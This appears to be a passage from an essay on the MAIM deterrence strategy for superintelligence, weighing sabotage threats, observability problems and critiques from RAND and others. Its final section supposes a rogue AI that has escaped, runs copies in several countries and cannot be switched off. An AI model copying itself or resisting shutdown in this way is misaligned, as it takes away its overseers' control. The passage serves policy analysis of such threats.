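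The difference is clearest in the advice about where to build. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted data centers kept away from people, whereas someone using a population as a hostage would want it within reach of the weapons. The threat they describe is also easier to believe than a threat of revenge, because a government that carried it out would be protecting itself from a future danger.

But a threat to strike first can bring back the gunfighter problem, because a government that expects sabotage may hurry, hide its work or attack its rival's data centres first. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with mutual assured destruction and worried that a policy of sabotage could make conflict more likely.

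A government also has to know when to act against a rival. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but progress towards superintelligence may consist of a better training method that a few researchers know about. Jason Ross Arnold made this argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The government may act too late to stop its rival, or so early that it bombs a data centre that was doing something harmless. Both mistakes are more likely if the rival disperses its work. Iraq continued its nuclear weapons work in secret after Osirak was bombed, and a government that lost its largest data centre the same way might spread its next project over many smaller ones.

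Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge of a rival's work, and that spies and hackers have many ways to learn about a large project. They also thought the alternatives were worse, since an unrestrained race could end with one state dominating the others or with nobody in control. Their first argument is reasonable, because a government may hold back if there is a fair chance its rivals will find out. But it does less to address the danger of a mistaken attack, which becomes more likely when the attacker is guessing.

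### An AI with no owner to threaten

MAIM could reduce the danger of a rogue AI before anyone has built one. A government that expects its rivals to attack a reckless project has a reason to abandon the project or show them that it is under control. Once an AI has escaped, the threat no longer works, because the government that built the AI may agree to every demand and still be unable to switch it off. Bombing the government's data centre would punish it even though it had complied, and copies of the AI elsewhere would keep running.

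The threat of bombing would deter the AI itself only if it valued each server or could not run anywhere else. Rival governments could also threaten any country where the copies were running, as the United States threatened Pakistan after September 11. That might persuade a government to search its data centres and hand over what it found. The threat would not help much if the government could not find the copies, or if they were already running in the country making the threat.
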